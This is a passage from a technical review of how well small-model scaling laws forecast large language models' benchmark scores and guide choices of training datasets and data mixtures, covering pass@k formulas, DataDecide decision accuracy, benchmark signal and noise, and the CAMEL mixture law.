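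The constants in each formula depend on k. On GSM8K, the irreducible part of the compute formula fell from about 2 at k = 1 to practically zero at k = 100, and the formula's exponent rose from 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 10,000. Allowing many attempts makes weak models informative, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a pass@1 of 0.1% on that problem but a pass@1,000 of about 63%. But a developer can't tell from a forecast of pass@10,000 how often the first answer will be right.

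At k = 1, the limits on the pass rate are very uncertain. An irreducible part of 2 means that even unlimited compute would give a pass rate of only 14%. The formula with size and data put the irreducible part at 3.87, which means a limit of 2%, although in theory the two limits should be equal.

Forecasts for GSM8K from the compute formula became reliable once the largest fitted model had at least about 1/100 of the target's compute, or 1/30 for k = 10,000. For k = 1 and k = 100, the relative error then levelled off at about 10%. This error is in the logarithm of the pass rate, so its effect on the forecast pass rate depends on the true rate. The forecast would be between 47% and 54% for a true rate of 50%, and between 1.4% and 3.0% for a true rate of 2%. The formula based on size and data fit the smaller models more closely but did not predict the target much better.

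Reference likelihood also gave similar errors, slightly smaller for few attempts and slightly larger for many. Its formula uses the target's measured G, which the other two did not use, but this extra information helped little. A developer would have to predict G before training, and the study did not test forecasts made from a predicted G.

The main strength of the reference-likelihood formula was stability. On GSM8K, its fitted constants hardly changed even when the largest fitted model had only 1/100,000 of the target's compute. The constants of the other two formulas settled only when the largest fitted model was within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute. On MATH, however, the reference-likelihood exponent was stable over a factor of only 100, compared with 1,000 for the exponent in the compute formula. The researchers do not know why the benchmarks differ.

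The Apple team used one formula for all values of k:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k.

The last term lets extra attempts help strong models more than weak ones. The team fitted the formula to HumanEval results with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations and 32 attempts. On the remaining results, which used more compute or more attempts, its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average, or 7.9%.

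None of these studies includes a full two-step forecast for the same written answers. The closest comparison is with Chen's group, whose two-step method predicted scores on HumanEval and TriviaQA to within 5% for its 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for its 13-billion-parameter model. Apple's direct power law missed by 5.1% and 6.2% on the same two tests, over a similarly short extrapolation. The evidence so far doesn't show a clear advantage to leaving out the loss when forecasting performance on written answers.

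## Are the forecasts good enough to choose training data?

Developers often forecast benchmark scores to choose between training datasets. For this purpose, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. If every forecast is ten points too low, the best dataset still ranks first, but even small errors can put the wrong dataset first when the scores are close.

### Two datasets one point apart

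Suppose a model would score 61% if trained on dataset A and 60% if trained on dataset B. Each forecast has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two errors are independent. The error in the predicted gap then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, almost three times the true gap. The forecasts would put A ahead 64% of the time, not much better than chance.

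Errors that both forecasts share cancel out in the gap between them. If each forecast's error has standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the gap has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation between the errors | Right order, true gap of 1 point | Right order, true gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

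Each forecast is equally inaccurate in all three rows. A step-2 curve with the wrong shape can produce shared errors because it shifts every forecast in the same direction. Random variation between training runs differs between datasets, as does the noise in a curve fitted to one dataset's models.

### 25 datasets at 14 sizes

To measure how often forecasts pick the right dataset, researchers have to train the large model on the losing datasets too. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and various filtered or mixed versions of web collections. On each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. (The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training text.) They trained every model on 100 tokens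 per parameter and used the billion-parameter models as the targets for the forecasts.

The team measured success by decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of datasets in the right order / all pairs.

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Each pair's correct order is set by the targets' average scores over the three seeds. Guessing gives a decision accuracy of 50%. Heineman and colleagues show that decision accuracy is a rescaled version of Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation, with τ = 2 × (decision accuracy) − 1, so a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

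The correct order of the datasets is a little uncertain. For some datasets, the target models' scores on most tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so no method can reliably order datasets that are a point apart.

The simplest method is to train one small model on each dataset and rank the datasets by its score. With models of 150 million parameters, this put about 80% of dataset pairs in the right order, judged by the average of ten tests in ranked classification. The tests are the ladder's eight plus BoolQ and WinoGrande. Each small model takes about 2% of a target model's compute, so testing all 25 datasets takes about half as much compute as training one target model.

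For comparison, the team made two-step forecasts with Bhagia's method, fitting separate curves for each dataset. The standard version predicted task loss from compute alone because the ratio of tokens to parameters never changed. The table shows the average error over datasets and tests for six of the eight versions, each fitted to all model sizes except the target's.

| Version | Average error (points) |
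|---|---|
| Two steps from compute | 3.1 |
| The same, with an artificial point at zero loss and without the first half of each run's checkpoints | 2.6 |
| The same as the first, without an irreducible loss | 3.2 |
| One step from size and data | 17.4 |
| One step from compute | 42.3 |
| Two steps from size and data | 65.4 |

An average error of 65 points means that many of the fits failed completely. They failed because the five constants in step 1 are hard to estimate accurately when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

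Even the good versions needed a lot of compute to reach this accuracy. The thirteen smaller models together used almost 80% as much compute as the target, and the largest alone used over 40%. At equal compute, none of the eight versions was better than a single small model for choosing datasets.

### Why the curves did not win

Ranking datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models mostly gives the right order, because these models all score lower than the target models by similar amounts. Fitting a curve for each dataset corrects this shared error, but that doesn't improve the ranking, and each fit adds a separate error that can change the order.

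Fitting a curve also requires training models of several sizes. Training every size up to 150 million parameters takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training the 150-million-parameter model alone. A developer who ranks datasets using a single model size can use the saved compute to train a larger model.

Unlike a ranking at one size, a curve can predict a crossover, where one dataset overtakes another as models grow. In the BETR experiments, for example, the curves predicted that strict filters would lose their lead at larger compute budgets. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80% figure that crossovers rarely decided the outcome, although the measured trends often crossed and it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Their target models used only about 50 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter models, and crossovers are more likely over a longer extrapolation.

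A curve with fewer constants per dataset should have less separate error. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, tried such a curve on the same models. They borrowed a formula from the theory of school and aptitude tests, in which the predicted probability of a correct answer to question j is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z))).

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and d describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The team estimated d and z for every question from models trained on five of the datasets. For each of the other 20 datasets, they then had to fit only the two constants of its ability line, compared with seven constants for the ordinary two-step forecast.

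The method used only 50 questions per test for each new model. It chose datasets better than the other curves did on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. On MMLU and the two ARC tests, it did about as well as a two-step forecast of the correct answer's probability. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the questions being too similar in difficulty. They did not compare the method with ranking datasets at a single model size.

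### Better measures for small models

Accuracy is a poor basis for ranking models that are close to guessing. Magnusson's team therefore tried four continuous measures on the small models, while still judging the targets by accuracy:

- the probability of the correct answer
- the total probability of all the options, right and wrong
- the correct answer's share of that total
- the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong option

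At small sizes, the first two usually did at least as well as any other measure, including accuracy. The last two behaved much like accuracy. This agrees with the finding by Schaeffer's team that the link with scale weakens once the formula includes the wrong options. The total works even though it counts wrong answers too. Magnusson's team suggests that this is because the wrong options usually come from the same subject as the right one, so a high total shows that the training data covered that subject.

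With these measures, small models predicted over 80% of decisions on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly the amount used for the 10-million-parameter model. For models close to the target's size, accuracy was a better predictor than either probability. On two mathematics tests, no measure on the small models predicted the targets' accuracy much better than guessing. Small models could predict which target would assign more probability to the correct answers, but a developer wants to know which would be more accurate.

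Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested another measure on the same 25 datasets in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had a strong model write out solutions to the test questions, then checked how often the next token in these solutions was among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving common tokens more weight. This measure ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly at about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking by accuracy needed over a tenth of the target's compute to do as well. However, they chose the measure from 80 candidates after seeing how each performed on these datasets, so it may do less well on new ones.

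How well small models rank datasets also depends on their training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs and finds that small models trained with standard learning rates can rank datasets badly. Choosing by such a ranking could raise the large model's validation loss by over 0.25 compared with the best choice. With very low learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was above 0.92 for all three architectures tested. Magnusson's team used a higher peak learning rate for its smallest models (0.014) than for its targets (0.0021), so its small models might have ranked the datasets better with other settings.

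### Signal and noise

Some tests are better than others for choosing data. Heineman and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of the score over a run's last checkpoints / average score.

The signal is how much a test's results differ between models trained with similar compute on different datasets, in this case the 25 datasets. The noise is the variation from checkpoint to checkpoint, which was also a sign of large errors in the ladder's forecasts.

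CommonsenseQA and MMLU show why both signal and noise are needed. In one comparison of the 25 datasets, the two benchmarks had almost equal signal (0.056 for CommonsenseQA and 0.054 for MMLU), but CommonsenseQA had more noise (0.01, compared with 0.004). The datasets' scores are about equally far apart on both benchmarks, but a chance fluctuation is much more likely to reverse the order of two datasets on CommonsenseQA.

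Across the ten tests, neither signal nor noise alone was related to decision accuracy, but their ratio accounted for about 63% of its variation. The team chose this definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the strongest relationship, which slightly inflates the result. Several simpler definitions did almost as well. The team tested the ratio only against decision accuracy. For the size of a forecast's error, they used noise alone, because the spread between datasets doesn't affect a forecast for a single dataset.

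A test's ratio also changes with model size. Among published models trained with about as much compute as a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the ratio was 40 for HellaSwag and 2 for the MATH competition problems. Among models comparable to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was 8 for HellaSwag and 10 for MATH. A test that is useful for small models may therefore be of little use for large ones, and vice versa.

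The team tried three ways to raise the ratio. The first was to drop the parts of a test with the lowest ratios. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions, keeping six topics raised it by 5 points. The team used these results to choose how many subjects to keep, so the gain would probably be smaller on new datasets.

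Low ratios might also indicate faulty questions. An earlier check had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of each subject's questions had errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because we would expect about seven by chance.

The second method was to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the order of the targets on an average of 30 tests. Part of the gain came from averaging the targets' scores, which a developer cannot do before training them. Averaging only the small models' scores gave 70.7%. In two-step forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, applying the method to only the small models reduced the error on 20 of the 30 tests, and the error for the 30-test average fell from 1.03% to 0.86%.

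The third method, replacing the usual score with task loss, was the most effective. The table gives the ratios for billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models.

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, task loss | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
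| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

These gains are less useful than they look. Heineman's decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and large models, so the last column shows how well the small models' task losses predict the order of the large models' task losses. A developer who wants the highest accuracy still needs that order to match the order of the large models' accuracies. The two orders may differ on GSM8K, since it was one of the two mathematics tests on which Magnusson's small models could not predict accuracy.

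### One law for every mixture

The choice is often between mixtures of the same sources in different proportions, such as more code or more mathematics. These mixtures form a continuous range, and a single formula can cover all of them. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) proposed one such formula, CAMEL, in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*.

The law treats a model's size M as a capacity that training divides among several hidden components of the data, such as factual recall or reasoning. If component i gets capacity mᵢ, its loss is Cᵢ + Aᵢ/mᵢ^aᵢ. Training is assumed to find the division that minimises the average of these losses, weighted by each component's share of the mixture. Solving this problem, with the approximation that the exponents aᵢ are nearly equal and the shares vary only mildly, gives a validation loss of

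L(r, M) = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ), with sᵢ = Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ.

Here rⱼ is the share of source j in the mixture, and tᵢⱼ is the share of component i within that source, so sᵢ is the component's share of the whole mixture. The derivation gives αᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + 1) and βᵢ = aᵢ. If aᵢ is 0.4, doubling a component's share lowers its term by 18%, and doubling the model's size lowers it by 24%.

If every β were the same, model size would scale all the terms equally, and the same mixture would have the lowest validation loss at every size. The law can predict that this mixture changes with size only if the exponents differ, and the derivation assumes the differences are small.

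The second step converts validation losses into accuracy with a sigmoid:

Acc = c + a/(1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + b)).

The team used losses on more than 200 validation texts. It fitted one mixture law per benchmark, directly to the weighted sum of these losses in the sigmoid's exponent, to avoid fitting a law for each text. The sigmoid predicted accuracy well on 20 checkpoints left out of the fit. But the fit used only 80 checkpoints, fewer than the number of weights, which means that many sets of weights could match them. The 20 held-out checkpoints also came from the same collection, so this was an easy test.

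Li and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a small part of the network. They trained six sizes, with 12 to 150 million active parameters, and varied the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of training. The sources were English, Chinese, code, mathematics and educational text. Starting from a mixture designed by hand, the team raised or lowered one source at a time by 20%, which gave 11 data mixtures and up to 66 runs for fitting the law. For a given budget, predictions were best when most runs were at the smallest and largest sizes.

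The target model had 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The team used each method to choose a data mixture, then trained the target model on each mixture. The scores are weighted averages over seven benchmarks, with weights that depend on the developer's goal.

| How the mixture was chosen | Balanced | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 49.6% | – | – | – |
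| Best mixture for small models | 51.4% | 44.8% | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Earlier law, size treated separately | 51.9% | 47.9% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Earlier law, size included | 52.6% | 49.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| CAMEL | 53.2% | 49.7% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

CAMEL came first for all four goals, and fitting it could take less compute than one full training run of the target model. Its lead over the best earlier law was only 0.3 to 0.8 points. For the balanced goal, nearly all of the lead came from HumanEval, where the 3-point difference is five of the test's 164 problems. CAMEL also used a better arrangement of small runs than the earlier laws, which used the same number at every model size, so the comparison doesn't show that its formula is better.

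The gain over the best mixture for small models is larger, at 1.4 to 4.9 points. According to the fitted law, larger models should get more educational text and less mathematics and code, which a ranking at a single small size could not reveal. Extrapolation worked better here than in the study by Magnusson's team. One likely reason is that all the mixtures share the same constants, whereas the earlier forecasts fitted new curves to each dataset. The shared constants apply only to these five sources, so a developer who adds a sixth has to train more small models.
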